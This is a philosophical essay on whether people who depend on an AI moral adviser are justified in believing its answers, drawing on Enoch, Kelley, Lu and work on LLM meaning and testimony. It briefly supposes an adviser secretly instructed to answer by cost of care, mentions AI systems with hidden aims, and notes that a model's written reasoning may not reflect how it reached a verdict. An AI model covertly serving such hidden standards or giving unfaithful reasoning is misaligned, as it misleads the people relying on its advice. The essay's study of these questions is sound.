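The connection with truth is indirect. The commitments of deliberation give us reason to deliberate, deliberation helps us to inquire, and inquiry produces true beliefs, for example about where to buy mushrooms. Kelley recognises that not every indirect connection with truth is enough. One could invent a theory on which a method justifies belief if it is both unreliable and needed for successful inquiry. This theory mentions truth, but it is absurd. So Kelley adds that whatever makes a method a source of justification must itself be some reason to think the method is reliable.

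Kelley uses two claims to argue that the account meets this condition. The first is that if a method that inquiry needs were unreliable, its users would normally find out and stop relying on it. They would then have much less reason to pursue the project that depended on it, and few of us would be successful inquirers. The second is that many of us are successful inquirers. So there is at least some reason to think that the methods inquiry needs are reliable.

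This argument works well for memory but much less well for a belief in irreducibly normative truths. If you often misremember where you parked, you will find out by walking to the wrong street. But if there are no irreducibly normative truths, the person looking for mushrooms will still choose a route, arrive at the farmers' market and find out whether mushrooms are on sale. Nothing on the way will reveal that the belief was mistaken, especially if normative truths cause nothing, as Enoch's view almost certainly implies. Kelley allows that the reason for thinking a method reliable may lose its force when we could not discover that it was unreliable, which seems to be our situation here.

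A false belief can also lead to many true ones. A chemist who is wrongly convinced that she will win a Nobel Prize may work harder and discover more, but her discoveries are no evidence that she will win. Kelley mentions the general worry about accepting one false belief to gain many true ones, but sets it aside because most contemporary theories of justification face it. That is a fair point about rival theories, but the worry is more serious for an argument meant to support one particular belief.

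Still, Kelley's version improves on Enoch's. It meets McPherson and Plunkett's requirement as worded, because it explains justification by what helps us reach the truth, and it rules out projects that have nothing to do with inquiry. It also depends less on a normative premise. Kelley says we should engage in the projects that successful inquiry requires, but whether a project helps creatures like us find things out looks like a factual question, which an error theorist could answer.

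Kelley answers Worsnip by weakening the condition for a method to be indispensable. A method now qualifies if giving up the beliefs it produces would greatly reduce our reason to deliberate, even if deliberation would still have some chance of success without it. It then does not matter that nobody infers the presuppositions of deliberation while deliberating, as long as deliberation depends on our believing them. But the original, stricter condition helped make Enoch and Schechter's account attractive. It is plausible that we may trust a method when we have no chance of success without it, but less plausible that we may trust one because we would lose our motivation, or even our reasons, to deliberate without the beliefs it gives us.

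The other objections largely stand. Kelley suggests that the cases of Sally, Declan and Marjorie no longer look like counterexamples once we appreciate how much successful inquiry depends on deliberation. That helps somewhat with Sparky, which gets all its evidence from Sally's inquiries and could not have decided where to look for any of it. But Sparky and Sally now have the same evidence, so it is still hard to believe that Sparky has less reason to think that there are ethical facts. Marjorie's case is unaffected, since deliberation during inquiry would also be pointless if her decisions had no effect. The same applies to free will. Our success in inquiry would be good evidence that we have free will if inquiry could not succeed without it, but if inquiry needs only the belief in free will, our success shows at most that people have that belief.

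Another difficulty is that a person deciding how to get to the market may need only facts about roads and buses. Kelley replies that someone who has found that driving is the best means still has to conclude that it makes most sense to drive, which is a normative conclusion. But Kelley claims only that this step is as plausible here as it is in Enoch's argument, so her reply will not persuade anyone who agrees with Lenman about sandwiches. Kelley also leaves open whether the commitment has to be a belief or could be a form of acceptance.

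None of this supports an argument from dependence on an AI adviser to belief in its answers. On Kelley's view, our justification for particular normative beliefs, such as that killing innocent people for no purpose is wrong, has to come from something like normative reflection, not from the needs of inquiry. Depending completely on an adviser might even weaken the case for believing that there are any normative truths. Kelley mentions a person who can hand over all the deliberation in her inquiries to somebody else, and treats her as too different from us to show what we need. If people handed over all such deliberation to AI systems, it would no longer be true that successful inquirers like them must deliberate.

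Kelley's point about unreliable methods applies to advisers, but not equally to all their answers. If the adviser wrongly told the woman that the market was open on Mondays, she would find it shut, but she might never discover the mistake if it wrongly told her that she ought not to move her father.

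## Whether an AI's output is a normative judgement

If we say that the adviser wrongly told the woman something, we assume that it told her something. The attribution claim, that an adviser's output is or expresses a normative judgement, conflates three questions. Does the sentence on her screen have its ordinary English meaning? Does the system assert it? Does the system judge that she ought not to move her father?

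In people, uttering a meaningful sentence, asserting it and believing it do not always occur together. An actor who says "You ought not to move him" on stage utters a meaningful sentence without asserting it. A cousin who says it only to please the woman asserts it without believing it, and an aunt who thinks it but says nothing makes the judgement without asserting it.

### Meaning

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's output does not mean anything. Their first premise is that what a person's words mean on a given occasion depends on what she intends to communicate. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, although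 her words are true as her listeners would naturally understand them. So her intention seems to help determine what she said. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models have no intentions of this kind. The software splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. They argue that because a model learns by predicting tokens, any beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, not about bats. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

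That last point is true only of the first step. Today's models then revise each token's vector using the surrounding text, so "bat" in a passage about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a passage about cricket. This means that something inside the model distinguishes the two uses, though it does not show that the model intends to refer to an animal.

The argument seems to pose a particular problem for "ought". "You ought not to move him" might concern the law, the family's customs, the father's health or morality. If only a speaker's intention could select one of these, and the system has no intentions, the sentence would not be about any one of them. But the woman had asked a question, and a question normally shows which standard is at issue. Most advice depends on the user's prompt in this way, and Hattangadi and Schoubye leave room for this when they discuss "tall", since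 they set aside outputs that depend on the prompt.

Several philosophers reply that a model's words inherit their meaning from the language it learned them from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss, give the example of a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it to refer to him. A model likewise gets its words from people who used them meaningfully.

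Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. But the aardvark's owner had to do something to break the name's link with the emperor, and a model does nothing comparable. The example shows that an intention can break a word's link to its past use, but it is less clear that a word needs an intention to keep that link.

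Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of its input, whereas a model responds only to statistical patterns. To show this, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writing had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would produce the same outputs as a model trained on our writing. That seems right, but a photocopier given the same page in both communities would also produce the same copy, and each copy would still mean what its original meant.

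A better objection is that a photocopier reproduces something that somebody meant, while perhaps nobody has ever meant the sentence about this woman's father. However, the conventions of English also cover new sentences, which is why we can read a sentence that fridge magnets happen to spell out. The two sides disagree about whether this means that the sentence has a meaning, or only that we can give it one.

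The woman may not have to settle whether the adviser's output is a normative judgement. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They think we read a model's outputs as we might read an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what we read into it ersatz meaning. Suppose someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat can. The person will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false, and will learn something true. Similarly, the woman can ask whether what she takes the adviser's sentence to say is correct, so the truth claim makes sense even if the sentence has only ersatz meaning. But in that case she could not treat the output as testimony. Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that if outputs assert nothing,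 any knowledge we get from them must come in some other way.

### Assertion

Even if the sentence is meaningful, there may be nobody who asserts it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models cannot make assertions, where asserting means passing on knowledge by giving one's word. When assertion goes as it should, the speaker is cooperative and has what the paper calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Such respect creates an obligation to return it, because if two people depend on each other's cooperation and only one provides it, the other is free riding.

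The woman would owe her sister an explanation or an apology for walking off while her sister was mid-sentence, but she owes the adviser nothing for closing the browser tab while its answer is still appearing. If the adviser respected her, though, she would owe it respect. Almotahari concludes that it does not respect her and therefore cannot be a cooperative speaker or assert anything.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take the opposite view. They point out that passengers can learn of a gate change from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement, and they think that if one announcement is an assertion, so is the other. Almotahari replies that the passengers learn it in different ways. In the best cases, we take a person's word partly because she cares about getting things right for us. A computer can be just as reliable without caring, but its announcement is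 then more like a clock reading or an animal's alarm call.

If we owe the adviser nothing, it doesn't clearly follow that it has no respect for us. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh someone's goal and act accordingly. Something that nobody could hurt might have that disposition, and we would then owe it nothing simply because it could not be wronged. Almotahari holds that the power to create the debt is essential to the attitude, and suggests that this power depends on being vulnerable, for instance to being made to feel small. But it is hard to see why an adviser must be vulnerable to be a good informant.

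A simpler reason to doubt that the adviser asserts anything is that people who assert things have to answer for them. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, holds that language models are sensitive to the norms of a language but entirely incapable of owning their commitments. If the sister's advice turns out badly, the woman can ask her to explain herself, and the sister may feel ashamed and be more careful next time. The adviser can output an apology, but it is doubtful that anything has taken responsibility. The company cannot easily answer for the advice either. An airport can answer for its announcements because its staff decided what passengers should hear, but nobody at the company has thought about the woman's father.

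None of this shows that the adviser makes no judgements. Almotahari accepts that some very young children cannot assert in this technical sense, because they cannot yet be cooperative speakers. A small child who complains that her brother got more cake may still judge it unfair.

Almotahari also questions whether models understand what they output. Someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, would not fully grasp what winning is. Similarly, understanding what it is for a sentence to be true involves knowing how to use truth to regulate what one asserts, and Almotahari thinks a speaker without discursive respect does not know how to do this. The paper presents this as a challenge for defenders of language models, not a proof. They could answer that knowing the point of a practice may not require caring about it, since a historian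 of chess who has no wish to win, or even to play, can understand perfectly well what winning is.

### Lu's three conditions

Lu offers a way to decide whether a system really has moral capacities. He asks when it would have an ethics of its own, as opposed to principles that its designers had imposed on it, and proposes three conditions:

- moral reasoning, which includes working out which moral principles it should follow as well as applying principles it has been given;
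- moral intentionality, which is intending to do what is right on the basis of principles it has reached by its own reasoning;
- moral reflection, which is examining its own moral principles critically and revising them when they turn out to be inconsistent.

The conditions concern what a system can do, so they do not require consciousness or feelings. Lu thinks that if a system met all three, and we could not explain its behaviour without them, it would be ad hoc to deny that it had its own morality.

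This is an argument from explanatory indispensability, and it avoids the main objection to using such arguments for moral facts. Harman doubted that we need the wrongness of burning a cat to explain your belief that it is wrong, but he assumed that we need your moral sensibility to explain it. Lu argues only for psychological capacities like this one, so an error theorist could accept his argument. For the same reason, the argument does not support the existence claim or the truth claim.

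Lu draws an analogy with a change in how people describe game-playing programs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive calculation and human-written rules for evaluating positions. Few thought it had any insight into chess. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, was different. It and its successors learned from play, eventually by playing against themselves, and found strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. It became natural to say that the program understood Go. Lu thinks something similar could happen with ethics. A system that gives good answers by following fixed rules or maximising a reward merely conforms to morality. If it dealt with unfamiliar cases in new ways, developed principles nobody had supplied, and taught people something about right and wrong, the best explanation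 would be that it had moral capacities of its own.

Someone might object that a clever enough mimic could do all of this without any such capacities. Lu answers that scientists attribute capacities when these best explain what they observe, without first ruling out every conceivable mimic. This is a good answer to someone who merely imagines a perfect mimic, but it is less convincing about language models. Unlike a program that learns Go by playing against itself, which has no human games to imitate, language models learn from an enormous amount of human moral argument, so imitation is an obvious explanation of how they produce more of it.

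Go also has a clear measure of success, so experts come to see a strange move as insightful if it keeps winning. There is no agreed way to tell whether a strange moral verdict is a discovery or a blunder. This makes it harder to credit a system with moral insight, but not necessarily harder to credit it with moral judgement, since a judgement can be original and still be bad.

Lu denies that current language models meet his conditions. He attributes their moral sentences to token prediction, not moral reasoning. He thinks they refuse harmful requests because of constraints that people imposed, and that they don't revise a moral framework when human feedback changes their answers. He also cites studies which found that the correctness of the intermediate steps a model writes correlates only weakly with the correctness of its final answer. If that is true of the woman's adviser, the paragraph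 of reasoning above its verdict may not record how it reached the verdict.

The point about prediction is weaker than it looks, because it describes the task a model was trained on, not how the model does it. Researchers have found that models trained only to predict missing words learn to encode parts of speech and which words in a passage refer to the same thing, although nobody had labelled either in the text. Predicting how a moral argument ends might similarly require something like following the argument. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. Lu was writing in early 2026 and argues largely from how models are trained, so his denial should not be extended to later systems without testing them. A researcher could give a system a case in which two principles it had endorsed conflict, and see whether it revises one and then applies the revised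 version to different cases without a reminder. If it did, and no similar discussion in its training text explained this, that would be evidence of moral reflection.

His conditions may be too demanding for the attribution claim. Most people get their moral principles from parents, teachers and friends, and many never work one out for themselves. The woman may believe that one must respect a competent adult's refusal only because her mother always said so, but she still judges that she must. AlphaGo did not choose the aim of winning either. So even if Lu is right that current models have no ethics of their own, they may still make normative judgements. Perhaps a system judges that someone ought to do something if it is in a state that responds to the relevant considerations and guides its later inferences and actions. Current models have a better chance of meeting that condition than Lu's,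 though philosophers would dispute whether they meet it and whether it is enough.

### An argument from using advice

One could also try to support the attribution claim by appealing to the needs of deliberation. The following argument is a reconstruction on the pattern of Enoch's, and neither he nor Lu puts it forward:

1. I cannot give up deliberating about what to do.
2. To use an output as advice in my deliberation, I must treat it as being about what I ought to do.
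3. So I am justified in believing that it is about what I ought to do.

The second premise is plausible. If the woman treated the sentence on her screen as a sample of a typeface, it could not help her decide anything. But treating the sentence as advice might be only a form of acceptance rather than belief, and the case of Marjorie suggested that needing something to be true is no evidence that it is. The argument also requires that she cannot deliberate without using outputs as advice, which is doubtful.

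It also has a problem of its own, because her deliberation might determine what the output is about while the system makes no judgement. Suppose she decides that heads will mean she may move her father and tails that she ought not to, and the coin lands tails. Tails now stands for an answer to her question, but only because she decided that it would. Likewise, when she asks her adviser a yes-or-no question, the question already contains both possible answers, and the output only has to pick one. According to Leighton, whether a model's outputs represent the world depends partly on whether it is enough for people to take them up in the right way. The coin example suggests that this can be enough for an output to be about what someone ought to do, but it is obviously not enough for anything to have made a judgement.

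Unlike a coin, an AI adviser can suggest something she had not thought of, such as that her father try a fortnight in the home before anyone decides. But we can still explain what the suggestion means by the conventions of English and her reading of it, without assuming that the system judges it to be a good one. So the output may well be about what she ought to do, as the argument concludes, but it does not follow that the system makes normative judgements. If it did, we would have to say that the coin makes them too.

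### What "ought" is for

Many philosophers connect the meaning of "ought" more closely with deciding. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who have a word for commending people, much as we use "good", but apply it to bold warriors who collect a lot of scalps. It seems natural to translate their word as "good", because they use it for the same purpose, and to say that they have terrible views about who is good. Hare similarly thought that "ought", in its primary meaning, entails an imperative. Most metaethicists now assume that the meaning of such words gives them their practical role, according to *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse* (Väyrynen 2022). Allan Gibbard, for example, explains "ought" by its connection with planning, and Ralph Wedgwood by rational rules that connect it with preferences and plans. *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (McPherson 2017) similarly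 analyses the practical "ought" by the norms of selecting something non-arbitrarily, which is close to what Enoch contrasts with merely picking.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons supported this kind of view with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts one by Hilary Putnam, in which a distant planet is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H2O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but when they say that water is not H2O they do not contradict us, because their word refers to different stuff. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "ought" as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other. But suppose that our use of these words depends, on the whole, on which acts produce the best consequences, while theirs depends on which acts follow certain rules. If moral words worked like "water", we and they would just be talking about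 different things. Most people feel instead that we would disagree with them about what is right.

Suppose a company has trained an adviser to apply "ought" to whatever keeps the cost of care down. The woman's sister says that the woman ought not to move their father, and the adviser outputs that she ought to. If "ought" refers to whatever regulates its use, the adviser's sentence means something like "moving him would be cheaper", which may be true and does not contradict what the sister said. If the meaning of "ought" instead depends on its role in deciding what to do, the two sentences conflict, provided the adviser's "ought" has that role.

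But the adviser has no father to move and may have no plans at all. It may reproduce the usual steps from "he has refused" to "you ought not to move him" without forming an intention. In that case "ought" has its practical role in the woman's life and in the language as a whole, but not in the adviser. That is enough for her to treat the two sentences as incompatible, as she would if she had found one of them in an old book, but not enough for the adviser to disagree with her sister. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth disagree with us partly because they deliberate and act on their conclusions. The adviser would be more like them if it made bookings for the woman and its conclusions about what she ought to do reliably controlled which ones it made.

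Väyrynen doubts that the practical role of "ought" is part of its meaning. Someone can sensibly say, "I ought to finish grading. I have absolutely no intention to do so, though." A lawyer can tell a client that he has to report a liability without caring whether he does. On the standard account in linguistics, "ought" has the same meaning in all these cases, and the context supplies a standard for ranking the possibilities. For example, "You ought to abstain from premarital sex" may be true if the question is how to live as a Roman Catholic, and false if the question is how to get the most sensory pleasure.

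If this is right, the adviser's lack of plans does not stop its "ought" from having the ordinary meaning. But the woman then needs to know which standard the sentence is about. Väyrynen argues that no single factor settles this, and that the earlier conversation and the speaker's intentions can both matter. If she asked what would be morally right, she can reasonably read the answer as a claim about what is morally right, even though the company's training has made it unreliable. If she only asked what she should do, and the company had secretly instructed the system to answer by cost, it is much less clear what the answer means. She could ask the adviser which standard it was using, but she would then be relying on another of its answers.

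The philosopher Matti Eklund has raised the stranger possibility that another community might have a word that plays exactly the same role in deciding what to do as "ought" but applies to different actions. In *Against SCHMOUGHT*, a defeated villain agrees that he ought to stop trying to destroy the world but insists that he "schmought" to carry on. If both claims are true, it is hard to see why anyone should side with "ought". *Against SCHMOUGHT* replies that nobody who uses a certain concept of "ought" can rationally accept that both are true. Anyone who judges that the villain ought to stop, and ought not to carry on, is committed to approving of his stopping and not of his carrying on. If "schmought" really has the same role, agreeing that he schmought to carry on would commit them to approving of that as well.

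If the adviser's "ought" plays no part in anyone's approvals or plans, this argument gives the woman no reason to worry, since she can treat the word as a label for cheap care and ignore it. But if she uses it as her own "ought" when she decides what to do, at least one of the adviser and her sister must be wrong about her father, and she cannot say that each is right in their own sense.

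## From there being a right answer to the adviser's being right

Suppose the existence claim and the attribution claim are both true. Then there is a fact about whether the woman may move her father, her need to deliberate justifies her in believing that there is, and her adviser has judged that she ought not to move him. The judgement could still be mistaken. Someone who wants reliance to support the truth claim might therefore try to apply Enoch's reasoning again, this time to the adviser's answer.

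Nobody seems to have published such an argument, so we have to build it from Enoch's premises. The nearest published case is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog in favour of eventually letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such systems could be more virtuous and more intelligent than we are, and that events may come to move too fast for human decision-makers. The point about speed treats our need for these systems as a reason to hand over decisions, not as evidence that their judgements are true. Bentham's Bulldog would also want strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, and a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

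### The argument for the care-home case

An argument on Enoch's pattern would run roughly:

1. It is not rationally acceptable for the woman to stop deliberating about what to do about her father.
2. Her deliberation needs the adviser's answers to be true.
3. We are epistemically justified in believing whatever such a project needs to be true.
4. The adviser's answer is that she ought not to move him.
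5. So she is justified in believing that she ought not to move him.

The premise about what the adviser's answer is comes from the attribution claim, and the step from need to justified belief comes from Enoch. We can grant that step here despite the objections to it, because without it the argument fails before it gets to advisers.

The opening premise goes a little beyond Enoch, who says that we may not give up deliberation as a whole. The woman could drop this one question, perhaps by leaving it to her brother, and still deliberate about everything else. But if her father has nobody else nearby, doing nothing is also a choice, and he will bear the consequences. So the premise is plausible in her case. That leaves the claim that her deliberation requires the adviser's answers to be true.

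### Electrons and answers

Enoch's remark that explanation does not need electrons in particular counts against that claim. Enoch calls our commitment to electrons "derivative" and "tentative" in a passage that Worsnip quotes. Explanation does need the general belief that whatever our best explanations refer to is likely to exist, and our commitment to electrons derives from that belief together with the scientific finding that our best explanations refer to them.

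A belief about the woman's father would likewise have to derive from two beliefs, that her question has a right answer and that the adviser gave that answer. Deliberation requires the first if Enoch is correct. But the second is the truth claim, which the argument was supposed to establish. Her deliberation would have just as much point if the right answer were that she may move him.

A defender could reply that most of us have never done the experiments that show electrons exist, and believe in them on the word of physicists, who are best placed to know. If the adviser deliberates better than anyone else the woman can ask, perhaps she can accept its finding about her father in the same way. She can, provided she has reason to think it is as good at such questions as physicists are at theirs. But we trust physicists because they check each other's experiments and because the devices that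 engineers build on their theories work. The fact that explanation needs electrons is not why we trust them, since we would need explanations just as much if physicists were incompetent.

The word "tentative" matters too, because physicists go on looking for better explanations. The woman could also hold the adviser's answer tentatively and drop it if she found better reasoning against it. But someone who relies on an adviser without checking its answers is not looking for better reasoning and will probably not find it.

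The argument also requires more than deliberation does. Enoch and Schechter allow that deliberating can be worthwhile even if some of a person's normative judgements are mistaken. So the woman's deliberation over the years could succeed even if this answer was wrong. At most, that success requires her judgements to be right reasonably often.

Enoch himself distinguishes the existence of normative truths from anyone's having found them. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, he describes them as truths that we discover when our normative inquiries are successful, which leaves open whether any given inquiry succeeds. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he accepts that realists need to explain how we could have access to such truths. They would hardly need to if the existence of a right answer were enough to show that somebody had it.

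### Three kinds of need

A defender can respond that the woman needs a method, asking the adviser, rather than a particular answer. This brings the argument closer to Enoch's general claim about basic methods and appeals to the first of the two layers of need that Worsnip distinguishes. If she has no chance of deliberating successfully without asking the adviser, she is prima facie justified in relying on it, and so in believing what it says about her father.

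Whether she has no chance depends on what we mean by needing an adviser. An adviser might merely be useful. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral adviser better informed, and better at processing information, than any human expert we trust. Such an adviser would be extremely useful, but a person could still deliberate fairly well without one. Enoch and Schechter say that a method isn't epistemically justified just because it is useful for something we value.

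An adviser might also be practically necessary. Suppose the hospital will discharge the woman's father on Friday. By then she has to read inspection reports on forty care homes, find out how his heart medication affects his balance, and learn the law on people who can still make their own decisions. With so much to read in so little time, perhaps she cannot decide well on her own. The argument about speed in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* concerns the same kind of need on a much larger scale.

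Even this is not enough, because Enoch and Schechter require that it be at least psychologically impossible to succeed without an effective method. They explain what a person can do in terms of abilities that stay fixed when her circumstances change, and the Friday deadline is one of those circumstances. We can apply their test to a case in which the company released a faulty update last month, so that following the adviser would lead the woman badly astray. With the same abilities, she could still decide well if the hospital gave her another fortnight or a social worker went through the reports with her. She could therefore succeed even though the adviser is ineffective, so the general claim does not apply.

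The claim requires a need that comes from a person's constitution, and some people may have one. A man with a brain injury might understand each reason for and against leaving his house, but forget one as soon as he considers the next. More time would not help him. He is the best candidate for this kind of justification, but Enoch and Schechter suggest in a footnote that someone who is constitutionally incapable of planning for the future may not be rationally required to plan. If the same is true of deliberation, the man may not be required to engage in the project that was supposed to justify his trust.

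It seems fair to answer that he can deliberate with help, so the requirement still applies to him. But then he needs someone or something that can weigh reasons reliably, and a patient brother might do that as well as an AI system. He also cannot infer from his injury that the system he happens to use is reliable.

The restriction to basic methods is a further obstacle. Enoch and Schechter use it to answer an objection about threats like the one the demon made to Hallie. They reply that if you adopted a foolish way of forming beliefs because you had thought about such a threat, you are not using it as a basic method, so their account does not apply.

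The same is true of a woman who trusts her adviser because she has worked out that she cannot manage without it. Her trust rests on other reasoning, so the adviser is not a basic method for her. The argument from reliance therefore cannot justify the trust of anyone persuaded by it. The argument might still apply to someone who has consulted an adviser since early childhood and never thought about why. But children trust their parents' word in much the same way, and we can ask whether such trust is justified without supposing that anything is indispensable.

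### Two advisers that disagree

Different models sometimes disagree about moral questions. Suppose the woman's brother depends on a different company's adviser as heavily as she depends on hers, and they describe their father's situation in the same words. Her adviser judges that she ought not to move him, but her brother's judges that she ought to. If dependence justifies belief, each of them is justified in believing their own adviser, even though one of them must be wrong.

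The woman and her brother could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions if she had only seen their father on his good days and her brother only on his bad ones. But here, strangely, nothing they know about their father accounts for the difference. They have different justified beliefs only because they have formed different habits. The problem is worse if the woman herself comes to depend on both advisers, one on her phone and one at work. She would then have equally good justifications for believing that she ought to move her father and for believing that she ought not to.

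Advisers can recommend different actions without contradicting each other. A financial adviser might recommend selling the father's house while a moral adviser recommends leaving him in it, because one is advising about money and the other about right and wrong. *AI as IA* raises the possibility that people will consult different AI advisers about different goals, as they now consult different experts, and then balance the advice, perhaps with the moral adviser's help. But if two advisers disagree about what she ought to do, all things considered, she cannot treat them as answering different questions.

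A defender could reply that the justification is only prima facie. Enoch and Schechter accept that slightly different rules can both be prima facie justified, but they point out that our other methods may still favour one of them. The defender could say the same about the two advisers' answers. Each has some support, and the woman is fully justified in believing one only when nothing of equal weight supports the other.

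This makes the argument consistent, but dependence then does very little to justify believing either adviser. If dependence is the only thing that supports either answer, and it supports both equally, her credence in each should be 0.5. For a yes-or-no question on which she had no opinion, that was her credence before she asked. To believe one answer over the other, she needs a reason to favour one adviser, such as that only one of them took account of the gas, or that one has been right more often. That reason would be just as good for someone who depended on neither.

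*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) treats the choice between competing AI experts as closely analogous to the older problem of how a layperson should choose between human experts who disagree. A patient whose two doctors recommend different operations might ask about their training, their results or who is paying them. It would be very odd for her to ask which one she was more used to relying on.

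### Losing the ability to decide

When the woman first used the adviser, she could have answered most of her questions herself. Suppose that after five years of asking it about everything, she no longer can. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) warns that if people systematically hand this kind of work to AI, "our moral muscles will just wither away".

On the argument from reliance, she now has a justification she lacked five years ago. Yet the adviser is no better than it was, and she has learned nothing new about it. The only change is that she has become worse at thinking about right and wrong. It was hard to believe that Declan lost some justification for his ethical beliefs when a demon switched off his ability to deliberate, and it is even harder to believe that the woman has gained some. If she had, a company could make its customers more justified in believing its product by discouraging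 them from thinking for themselves.

A defender may point out that we depend completely on perception and memory, and nobody thinks this discredits them. A man who goes blind comes to depend much more on his hearing, and he is surely justified in trusting it. Enoch and Schechter likewise accept that creatures with very different sense organs would be justified in relying on those organs. The defender may then ask why the woman should be any worse off because she now relies on her adviser.

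The woman need not be worse off merely because she depends on the adviser. But the reply has to show that dependence improves her position, and the blind man's case doesn't show that. He was already justified in trusting his ears when he could see, and a faint hum is no better evidence of a car now than it was then. In one respect he is worse off, since he can no longer check for the car by looking. The woman has also lost a way of checking. While she could still judge cases for herself, she might have noticed that the adviser nearly always sided with whoever was consulting it.

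Her decline should affect her confidence in one way. Suppose again that the adviser answers yes-or-no questions like hers correctly 90 per cent of the time, that she does so 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If her own accuracy falls to 55 per cent, her credence in the adviser's answer should change as follows:

| Her own accuracy | When they disagree | When they agree | Average over all cases |
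|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 55 per cent | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

When they disagree, she should side with the adviser more confidently than before, because her own opinion is now less reliable. This may be why it seems natural to say that a person with poor judgement has more reason to trust an adviser. But their agreement should also reassure her less, and her average confidence in the adviser stays the same. The calculation assumes that the adviser is 90 per cent accurate, and becoming a worse judge does not help her find that out.

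If many people lost the skill, the advisers might get worse too. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* argues that working through ethical questions matters at least as much as the answers, because it renews the shared practices that inform other people's judgements. Those practices also inform what people write, which language models learn from. So people could come to depend increasingly on advisers that had fewer examples of good thinking to learn from.

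### Taking an adviser's word

The version of the argument that best survives these objections leaves need out of it. If a passer-by tells you that the station is on the left, you normally believe her without first investigating whether she is reliable. Many philosophers think you are entitled to. In the sense made popular by the philosopher Tyler Burge, an entitlement is a justification that a person can have without being able to say what it is. One could then argue:

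1. We are entitled to believe what other people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it.
2. An AI adviser's answer is like a person's word in whatever respects give us this entitlement.
3. So the woman is entitled to believe the adviser's answer unless she has reason to doubt it.

This avoids the difficulties about dependence. Someone who doesn't need an adviser would have the same entitlement as the woman, and she would not strengthen hers by losing her skill. If her adviser disagrees with her brother's, anyone who hears both has a reason to doubt each, as with two witnesses who disagree.

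The premise that an adviser's answer is like a person's word is much harder to defend. *Artificial Persons* (2026) offers some support by crediting the most advanced language models with considerable normative competence. According to the paper, they can identify what matters morally in unfamiliar cases, and changes in how a case is presented affect their judgements less than most people's. The paper adds that this may not amount to the full moral capacity it is concerned with, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. Still, we often take the word of strangers about whom we know far less.

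On the other side, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if nobody can hold machines responsible for what they do, this also affects when their outputs can give us reasons for belief. A passer-by who sent people the wrong way for fun would have to answer for it. If responsibility matters because it makes people careful, thorough testing by the developers might replace it. The woman would not need to know about the tests, just as she does not need to know why passers-by seldom lie about stations. But somebody would have to run them, and they would have to cover questions like hers. If instead we may believe people partly because they take responsibility for what they say, testing is not a substitute.

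Perhaps the comparison with people is the wrong place to start. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, considers whether beliefs acquired this way are like beliefs based on testimony or like beliefs based on instruments such as thermometers, and rejects both comparisons. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new challenge to those methods. Bell thinks we can still make progress by treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as a scientist uses a model. But an inference from a model is only as good as the model's likeness to what it represents, in the respects that matter to the question. For the woman's question, the likeness that matters is in whatever entitles us to believe people, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

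Even if the adviser were exactly like a person, she would have less reason to believe its moral judgements than one might think, because our default trust in other people is much weaker on moral questions, especially disputed ones. You would probably believe a stranger who told you the time, but if he told you that you ought not to move your father into a care home, you would want to know why he thought so and what he knew about your father. She might believe a friend's moral judgement more readily, but she would have years of evidence about the friend.

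If she does have a default entitlement, several things could defeat it, including an obvious flaw in the adviser's reasoning. In one experiment in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* by Landes, Francis and Everett, a language model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its moral recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. This is roughly how default trust should work, since it lets people accept advice without reasons but not when something is clearly wrong. Such trust would not protect her from an answer that is wrong but sounds sensible.

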